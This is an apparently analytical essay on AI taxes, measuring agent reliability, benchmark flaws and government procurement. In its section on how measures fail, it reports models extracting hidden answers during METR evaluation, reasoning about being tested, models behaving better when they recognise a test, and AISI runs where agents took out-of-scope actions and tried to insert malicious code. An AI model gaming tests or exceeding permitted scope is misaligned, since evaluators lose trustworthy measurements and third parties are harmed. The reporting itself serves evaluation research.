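The AI taxes that members of Congress proposed in 2026 were mainly about jobs and the distribution of wealth. A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their AI revenue (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). In October, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft that would tax data-centre operators to help displaced workers and would end several of the industry's tax breaks, including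 research credits (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest tax, a one-time charge of 50% of a company's stock. *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (Leddy) reports that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI and would fund yearly payments to Americans. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. This matters for safety because a regulator that delayed a dangerous model would also reduce the value of the public's shares.

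Congress has enacted none of these proposals, but Virginia's electricity tax became law when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it as part of the state budget on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and applies to data centres whether or not they run AI. The state keeps at most $600 million a year, which the tax raises at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Above that level, the average rate after refunds falls as electricity use grows. If operators used 80 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, it would fall from 1.1 cents to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

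Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that the exemption saved operators $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. That is more than the new tax can raise in a year. Legislators are due to receive recommendations on the exemption by December 15, 2026. Maine has repealed its exemption, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These changes make computing more expensive for developers regardless of how safe their models are.

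Voters seem receptive to AI taxes. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stronger taxation if AI produces extreme inequality. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". But this support depends heavily on fears about jobs and inequality. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the worst predictions about employment had not come true. That could weaken the case for a new tax even if the danger of accidents were growing.

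A safety credit avoids some of the opposition because it costs developers nothing. Arbel considers it more realistic than new mandates at a time when Washington favours deregulation. It would still compete with other uses of public money, including other AI credits. A bipartisan House bill, for example, would offer a credit for 30% of the cost of training workers in subjects such as prompt engineering and AI ethics, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to Osmonbekov.

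## Measuring whether an AI system is reliable enough

A tax credit for buyers of certified products would improve safety only if those products failed less often or less badly than uncertified ones. Checking this requires measuring reliability, which is how consistently a system does what it should, without harmful failure, under stated conditions. Contracts that pay for reliability and laws that protect reliable developers from lawsuits require the same kind of measurement. The usual benchmark score, the share of test tasks a system gets right, measures only part of reliability.

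### Properties that one score hides

Suppose two agents (AI systems that take actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds) each have a 90% success rate on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 90 tasks and fails the other 10, while the second has a 90% chance of completing each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will complete 90 tasks all five times, and the second only about 59. A customer could learn which 10 tasks not to give the first agent, but would have to check all of the second agent's work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore includes a measure of how often all repeated trials succeed.

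Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose separate scores for four properties besides accuracy. The table gives the main idea of each and a way a bad system could score well on it.

| Property | Score | How a bad system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of attempts that succeed | Fail rarely but disastrously |
| Consistency across repeated runs | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task | Fail every time |
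| Robustness to changed conditions | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 | Do equally badly under both |
| Knowledge of its own errors | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and result | Fail every time and predict it |
| Severity of failures | 1 minus the probability of breaking a rule times the average severity | Cause one catastrophe in thousands of harmless tasks |

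Keeping these scores separate from accuracy is useful for research but risky when a supplier's payment depends on them. The robustness score is a ratio with performance under normal conditions as the denominator, so a supplier could raise it by doing worse under those conditions. A buyer would also have to set a minimum accuracy.

An agent's confidence can also be right on average without helping users decide which work to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for failures as for successes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

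The severity score understates large differences in harm. It counts a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. If the minor violation costs $100 to fix and the serious one destroys a $1 million database, the first agent does an average of $4 of damage per task and the second does $10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide the catastrophic failures.

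### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, another benchmark. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each model finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they used a language model to check for violations such as incorrect refunds.

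Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably. The newest models broke the rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

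These results give buyers reason to distrust accuracy scores, but the method is too coarse to decide a payment. With 26 customer-service tasks, one task is worth nearly 4% of the score. With only five attempts, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average a consistency score of 0.2, when it should score 0. The study also used only one software setup per benchmark, and developers have released stronger models since.

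### Longer tasks and higher standards

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. If the system or a separate checker fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the completion rate rises from 37% to about 90%.

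METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer, using real tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that METR expects the model to complete with a given probability. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April, the figures were probably at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes. An employer who wanted Opus 4.6 to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% would have had to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

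METR fits a curve to each model's results. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success probability p as

H(p) = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, and the formula then gives a 99% horizon of only 19 seconds.

That number is an extrapolation, and METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which would put the 99% horizon at around four minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. If a contract based payment on the 50% horizon, a supplier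 could lose money by fixing its model's failures on short tasks.

### How many clean trials are enough

The reliability a buyer needs depends on how much a failure costs and whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a human assistant. Suppose checking a task costs $5 and always catches a failure. If a failure costs $1,000, leaving the agent unsupervised saves money only when it fails on fewer than 0.5% of tasks. If a failure costs $1 million, it must fail on fewer than five tasks in a million.

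An evaluator can test such a limit by running n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and showing that it is below five in a million takes 600,000. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 630. The evaluator would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

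A test this strict also fails many good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 97% chance, it would have to fail only once in 100,000 trials. Retakes can make the test too lenient. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a supplier that could take the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of passing at least once. The evaluator therefore has to count every attempt.

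Repeating the same tasks doesn't provide independent trials. According to METR, on tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and varied on the rest. If failure depended entirely on the task, running 300 tasks ten times each would provide only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only a fraction s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s·n), so missing half of the failures doubles the bound.

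### Failures too rare to test for

American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A developer can run far more copies of a model than an airline can fly planes, and a million copies would need only four months, though the developer might have replaced the model by then. The trials would also have to include the situations that lead to catastrophes, which people often fail to anticipate. Repeated trials can't measure the accident probability in the small model of safety spending, because it applies to a whole release and nobody can release a system 3,000 times to see how often it ends in disaster.

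Engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore study how each part could fail and combine the results. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail once in a million attempts, and an evaluator can test each with about 3,000 trials. But if the second fails a tenth of the time when the first does, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Shared failures are a serious concern when one AI model monitors another, because similar models may miss the same things.

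### When the model changes

A certificate applies to the version that the evaluator tested. An update may improve a system on average and still introduce a new failure, so strictly speaking the evaluator has to repeat the full test after each one. Running the old and new versions on the same few hundred tasks would reveal a large change cheaply, but 300 trials without a failure would show only that the new version fails less than 1% of the time. If grading one trial cost $50, a full set of 3,000 would cost $150,000, or $1.8 million a year for monthly updates. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a small supplier might not be able to.

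A buyer could insist on keeping one version of the model, but would then miss security fixes. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when its databases, its tools or the requests it receives change. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on American defence purchasing, recommends further testing after deployment to detect this, but notes that experts haven't agreed how often to do it. A certificate could name the model version, the software around it and the permitted uses, and lapse when any of them changed substantially, much as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit findings. Someone would have to decide which changes were substantial, and suppliers would argue that very few were.

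### How measures fail when money depends on them

Even a widely respected test can quickly stop being useful. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

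OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that problems and solutions had leaked into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, the models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of details in the description.

The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some automatic tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If they could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could not score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that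 OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on notes about a later version of the software. A bonus for scoring above 85% would therefore have rewarded developers whose models remembered such details from training.

Graders can also be too lenient. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grading. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

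Grading errors matter more as the required reliability rises. If 2% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect system scores 98%, and no supplier can honestly demonstrate 99%. Errors can be much more common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

A model can also exploit a test without having seen the questions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden information about expected answers on some tasks. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If a contract had promised payment for a horizon of 24 hours, payment would have depended on how the contract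 counted cheating.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 122 runs across seven models. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

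The institute deliberately made the conditions permissive, so a buyer can't treat those counts as a failure rate for ordinary use. A model can also look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment.

If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of ordinary uses but recognises a fraction a of tests and behaves well in all of those, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of r·(1 − a). With r at 1% and a at 90%, the measured rate is 0.1%, and running more trials only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong figure. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because training could have taught it to avoid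 detection. Telling whether that model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Secret tests, monitoring and proof

OpenAI recommends tests that experts write and keep private. Keeping the questions private makes leaks less likely but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Even private questions reach a company's servers when an evaluator runs them, so when METR runs its private tasks on open models hosted by outside companies, it requires those companies to retain no data.

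Small sets of private questions also give noisy results. When METR removed the public tasks, which made up about 15% of its collection, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model was simply very good at a handful of them. More long tasks would help, since only 31 of the collection's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more when METR introduced it in January (METR, 2026).

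Rabanser and colleagues suggest tests that software can vary automatically, for instance by renaming fields or making different tools fail. Such tests are easy to refresh and hard to memorise, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar variations, which would improve its score more than its performance on unfamiliar work.

Monitoring after deployment supplies far more trials. If a service handles a million tasks a day, three days with no observed failures could show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, provided that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, the same record shows only that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Monitoring is therefore most useful for frequent failures that customers can see. It is a bad way to learn about catastrophes, because they have to cause damage before monitoring can detect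 them.

Incident reports can show why a failure happened and how much harm it did. To calculate a failure rate from them, a buyer also needs to know how many tasks the system performed. Tying payment to the number of reports would give suppliers a reason to report fewer incidents, so a buyer would have to penalise concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, so it requires no sampling. For example, a proof can show that a program never reads memory outside the area reserved for it. Such proofs can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

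A proof covers only a property that someone has defined mathematically. Nobody has such a definition of good medical advice, so nobody can prove that a chatbot always gives it. But a proof can cover the ordinary software through which a model acts. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that refuses any transfer above $10,000 without a person's approval. A proof that the program enforces this rule holds whatever the model produces, even after the model is updated, as long as the program stays the same. The agent could still make a thousand bad payments of $9,999 each, so the program would also need a daily limit. The person approving larger transfers could also make a mistake.

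## Government purchasing that pays for demonstrated reliability

Governments buy AI to process benefit claims, answer taxpayers and analyse intelligence. An agency that can measure how often a system fails can base its purchases on the result, so that developers earn more for more reliable products.

### Three ways to buy reliability

In the simplest design, the agency refuses bids from suppliers that have not met a stated standard, such as a maximum failure rate or a completed outside audit. This costs the government little, but like a tax exemption with a single cutoff, it gives suppliers already above the standard or far below it little reason to improve.

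Under a milestone contract, the government pays the supplier each time the system reaches an agreed level of reliability. The supplier risks doing unpaid work if the system misses a milestone, and the government may pay for the early stages of a product that never becomes good enough.

An advance purchase promise commits the government to buy a fixed amount of the first product that meets a standard. If none does, the government pays nothing. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, but only after regulators authorised it and Pfizer delivered the doses. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a similar promise for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poorer countries.

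Such promises are harder to write for AI. Vaccine makers already had a regulator with established trials, whereas an AI test may be out of date before any system passes it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was out of date within 18 months. Developers must also believe that the government will pay, and American agencies generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. If a promise would bring the winner $200 million in profit, a developer that sees a 25% chance of being first, and a 50% chance that the government will still pay if it is, would spend at most $25 million on the attempt.

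### One milestone contract from start to finish

Suppose a tax agency wants an AI agent that reads taxpayers' letters and corrects their accounts. The contract specifies which letters the agent will handle, in which languages, and which records it can access. It defines a failure as a wrong change to an account. It also names the version of the model, an arbitrator for disputes, and an independent laboratory that the agency chooses and pays. The figures below are invented.

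| Stage | What the supplier must show | Payment | What the agency may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A working system and an agreed test plan | $2 million | Send the system to the laboratory |
| Independent test | No wrong changes in 300 unseen cases | $9 million | Use it while staff check every change |
| Supervised use | At most 20 wrong changes in 30,000 checked cases | $5 million | Stop checking routine cases |
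| Wider use | A year within the same limit, judged from random samples | $4 million | Extend it to every office and renew the contract |

At each stage, the agency requires only the reliability needed for the next use. If a system handles 300 cases without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, which is good enough while staff check everything. If it fails at most 20 times in 30,000 cases, the agency can be equally confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. This larger test is fairer to good suppliers than requiring 3,000 cases without a failure. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 cases would usually fail the 3,000-case test, but it has a 92% chance of passing the larger one. The extra cases cost the agency little because its staff are already checking them.

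A supplier that fails the independent test may repair the system and try once more on new cases, for half the payment. A second failure ends the contract, but the supplier keeps the $2 million for preparation and the agency keeps the test results. If random samples later show too many wrong changes, staff go back to checking every case and payments stop until the supplier fixes the problem. If the model changes substantially, the laboratory must test it again.

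### How large the payment must be

Suppose $3 million of extra work would raise the supplier's chance of passing the independent test from 40% to 80%. With a payment of M for passing, and leaving the retest aside, the work pays only if

(0.8 − 0.4)·M > $3 million,

so M must exceed $7.5 million. In general, M must exceed the cost of the work divided by the increase in the chance of passing. If the agency offered $5 million, the supplier would do better to skip the work and take its 40% chance.

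To raise its chance of passing a 300-case test from 40% to 80%, a supplier must cut its system's failure rate from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 1,340. Both rates are well inside the 1% limit, but a system only just inside the limit would usually fail the test, so the agency is paying for a margin of safety. Even at 1 in 1,340, the supplier would have little more than a one-in-three chance of passing the supervised stage, so it would have to keep improving the system.

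A payment large enough to justify the extra work may still be too small to attract a bid. If the basic system costs $7 million to build, the supplier spends $10 million in total and receives $2 million for preparation. With an 80% chance of earning M, the supplier can expect to recover the remaining $8 million only if M is at least $10 million. Expected profit from the later stages lowers that minimum, since passing the test qualifies the supplier for them.

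Allowing retests weakens the incentive. If the supplier could resubmit the same system once for the full payment, its chance of passing at least one test would be 64% without the extra work and 96% with it. The work would then raise the chance by only 32 percentage points, and M would have to exceed $9.4 million. Halving the payment for a second attempt lowers the threshold to $8.3 million, which is below the contract's $9 million.

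### Gaming, disputes and small suppliers

Fresh test cases make it harder for a supplier to train for the test, but the supplier could still game the contract in other ways. The agent could avoid failures by passing every difficult letter to a human, so the contract also needs a minimum share of letters that the agent must complete. The supplier's employees could quietly correct the agent's work during the supervised stage, or the supplier could switch to a cheaper model after the last test. Complete activity logs and unannounced retests would make both kinds of cheating riskier. Officials who championed the purchase may also want the agent to pass, so the laboratory should report to someone outside the project.

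In the 300-case test, a single failure decides whether the supplier receives $9 million. If that failure involved an ambiguous letter from a taxpayer, the supplier has a strong reason to hire lawyers. The two sides can prevent some disputes by agreeing on examples of failures before the test and by having two people grade each case separately. In the supervised stage, one disputed case matters only if the number of failures is at the limit.

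A large developer can absorb a 20% chance of earning nothing from the test, but a start-up that earns nothing might go bankrupt. Tomei and colleagues warn that the cost of meeting procurement standards keeps companies out and may reduce competition. Paying more for preparation would help small suppliers, but money the agency pays before the test doesn't depend on the result. Paying for the test itself, as in the example, lowers the cost of bidding without weakening the incentive to be reliable.

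### NASA's cargo flights and the Apollo programme

NASA used milestone payments to develop commercial spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. In 2006 it signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler that fixed a payment for each completed step, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight. Rocketplane Kistler earned about $32 million of a possible $207 million but could not raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended its agreement in 2007. NASA then signed an agreement with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX earned $396 million and Orbital $288 million, and each company paid more than half of its own development costs.

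The arrangement saved a lot of money. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in NASA's usual way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $390 million on the Falcon 9 and its smaller predecessor. NASA also limited its loss by ending the Rocketplane Kistler agreement early. But that company had missed a financial milestone, which illustrates how such requirements disadvantage suppliers without rich backers.

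Besides the milestone payments, the prospect of large orders attracted the companies. In December 2008, before either company had flown to the station, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. Those orders were worth about five times as much as the milestone payments. An agency that offered AI developers milestone payments without a credible prospect of large later purchases should expect a weaker response.

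NASA's demonstration flights showed that the spacecraft could reach the station, but one or two successful flights are too few to reveal much about a failure rate of a few percent. Orbital went on to lose its third regular cargo flight in October 2014, and SpaceX lost its seventh in June 2015. Reliability is easier to measure for AI, because an agency can run an agent on thousands of cases before relying on it.

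Tomei and colleagues use the Apollo programme as their example of strict procurement standards making technology more reliable. They credit the standards with advances in microelectronics, software and navigation, but give no figures. The federal purchasing regulation they describe dates from 1984, after Apollo had ended. Apollo's planners aimed for a 99% chance of a successful mission and a 99.9% chance of bringing the crew home. Confirming the second figure through flights alone would have taken about 3,000 flights without a loss, and Apollo flew 11 crewed missions. NASA relied instead on testing parts and inspecting suppliers' work. Even so, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

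Apollo also had far more influence over its suppliers than any government now has over AI developers. In 1963 its guidance computer used about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States, so a manufacturer that ignored the programme's requirements gave up most of the market.

### What current purchasing rules require

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the main rules on how U.S. federal agencies buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates agreements that other agencies can use. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, adds its own rules.

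| Rule or agreement | Main aim | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21, April 2025 | Wider use of AI by agencies | Agencies must test and monitor high-impact systems |
| OMB memo M-25-22, April 2025 | Efficient purchasing and American products | Risk management, without a common failure limit |
| OMB memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Accuracy and political neutrality | Accuracy as a principle, without a failure limit |
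| GSA agreements, August 2025 | Low prices and wide access | No payment for measured reliability |
| Defense Department AI strategy, January 2026 | Freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose | None in the "any lawful use" clause |
| EU model contract clauses, revised March 2025 | Compliance with the AI Act | Tests against thresholds set in advance; voluntary |

When the White House (2025) announced the two April memos, officials blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for agencies' slow adoption of AI. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test high-impact systems, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit, before using them. But the agency is responsible for the testing, and a supplier earns nothing extra for a good result. M-25-22 covers purchasing. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) lists a preference for American AI, risk management obligations and protections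 for interoperability, which lets an agency's systems work together.

M-26-04 sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that models must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate and open about uncertainty, and must not deliberately favour a political ideology. The first principle overlaps with reliability, but a supplier can satisfy it without showing how often its model is wrong. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their policies and that the memo exempts the Defense Department's national security systems, where a failure could do especially serious harm. The memo also exempts models under free, open-source licences, though OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence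 Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to examine those models before using them. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the memo to the department's contracts in May.

Another budget office memo may discourage milestone contracts. Butzel Long's *New OMB Memo Elevates Drive To Prioritize Commercial Procurements* (2026) reports that agencies must now justify buying products that are not commercially available. An agency could still attach a reliability test to a chatbot subscription, but might have to justify buying an AI agent built to its own specification.

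The US military has long tested weapons, and a 2023 directive requires realistic tests of autonomous ones. For AI more generally, the Federation of American Scientists memo on defence purchasing says that the Department of Defense lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks. It proposes that suppliers take part in benchmark tests before the department awards a contract, and that a military team attack each system to find its weaknesses. Part of the funding would come from adding $10 million to an existing $10 million testing and research budget. Tomei and colleagues suggest the department's cybersecurity certification as a model for AI standards. That certification shows how well a supplier protects sensitive information, but not how often its AI agents make mistakes.

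The EU's model clauses come closest to the contract in the example. Public buyers can copy them into a contract for a high-risk system and fill in the required accuracy and the method for measuring it. The clauses are voluntary and do not tie payment to results, but an agency could add a payment schedule that does.

### OpenAI's condition for government buyers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes, as a minimum, that all federal agencies ban frontier systems from government computers and devices unless the systems have undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models. The evaluation would cover the system as people use it, including its safeguards.

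Under this wording, a system only has to undergo an evaluation, so an agency could still buy one that did badly. Evaluators' reports would help agencies choose, but a developer would have a clear financial reason to improve only if agencies also set a passing level or preferred better results.

Khan (2026) calls the purchasing condition one of the more enforceable parts of OpenAI's plan, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new legal power. Khan's commentary, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same title as the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. However, no recognised evaluation exists yet. OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal evaluation center, to develop methods and certify assessors, which Khan expects to take years. Until then, agencies would have to ignore the condition, stop using frontier AI or accept whatever evaluations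 the established developers already have. Accepting those evaluations could limit the approved suppliers to a few established developers.

Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could evaluate their models itself instead of waiting for a private profession to develop. An earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its maximum for 2026. Khan's objection is therefore mainly about timing and money. An agency that needs one system for one task can write its own test now, as the tax agency does in the example, because it doesn't have to measure every danger a frontier model might pose.

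OpenAI's plan would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The purchasing condition could still keep that model out of government. This would protect agencies from an overloaded evaluator's mistakes, but the developer would lose government sales because of a delay it did not cause.

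### Catalytic regulation

Arbel calls policies that reward safety instead of punishing its absence "catalytic regulation". They include the tax credits for research and for buyers of certified products, public honours, and preferential treatment in government purchasing. Under an "AI Safety Charter", companies that lead on safety would receive priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Arbel models this use of the government's purchasing power on Operation Warp Speed, the programme behind the Pfizer order.

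The charter could reward work that a milestone contract does not, such as publishing safety research that competitors can also use. Priority for contracts would give the developer an advantage over its competitors. If agencies let charter members win with bids up to 10% above the lowest, membership would be worth up to $2 million on a $20 million contract.

But a member company with excellent safety research could still sell the agency an unreliable claims agent, so the charter would work better as an addition to product tests than as a substitute for them. It would also need a way to decide which companies lead on safety, and safety scores that rise with general ability are a poor guide to that.

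Arbel argues that companies can game tax credits but can't reliably fake prestige, and proposes a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard. The evidence comes from other industries. A federal study estimated that a national quality award, which carries no cash prize, produced about $820 in benefits for each dollar it cost. Workplaces in a voluntary safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but safer workplaces are probably more likely to join, so the difference doesn't show that the programme halves injuries. Developers could also train their models for a leaderboard's tests.

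### How much money the government can withhold

Tomei and colleagues describe the US military, with a yearly budget of $916 billion, as the world's largest single customer. Its direct purchases from frontier developers are small by comparison. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Spread evenly, the full amount would be $25 million a quarter, or about 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling, which brings the combined maximum to $800 million. If the department spent all of that in a single year, it would equal 4% of the annualised revenue that OpenAI alone had passed in 2025.

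The Federation of American Scientists cites a rise of over 1,200% in the value of federal AI contracts between 2022 and 2023. The Brookings Institution found about the same growth and put the contracts' potential value at $4.6 billion in 2023. But that figure includes options that agencies may never use and work by many companies that don't train frontier models.

Suppose Anthropic made a 30% profit on $100 million a year of defence work. It would spend at most $30 million a year on extra reliability to keep that business. That could give one agency a much better product, but it is probably too little to change how a frontier developer trains its main models. The same contract could determine nearly all the development decisions of a small supplier that earns most of its income from government.

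Some federal agencies have paid almost nothing for AI services, so withholding payment for unreliability would give them little leverage over developers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their services to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. By the formula above, a $1 payment would justify spending only 40 cents on work that raised the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. The developers presumably wanted users, prestige and later sales, so an agency with a free or nearly free product would have to make renewal or wider access depend on reliability.

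### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government used its purchasing power against Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the military used its model Claude. Anthropic's terms for defence work prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

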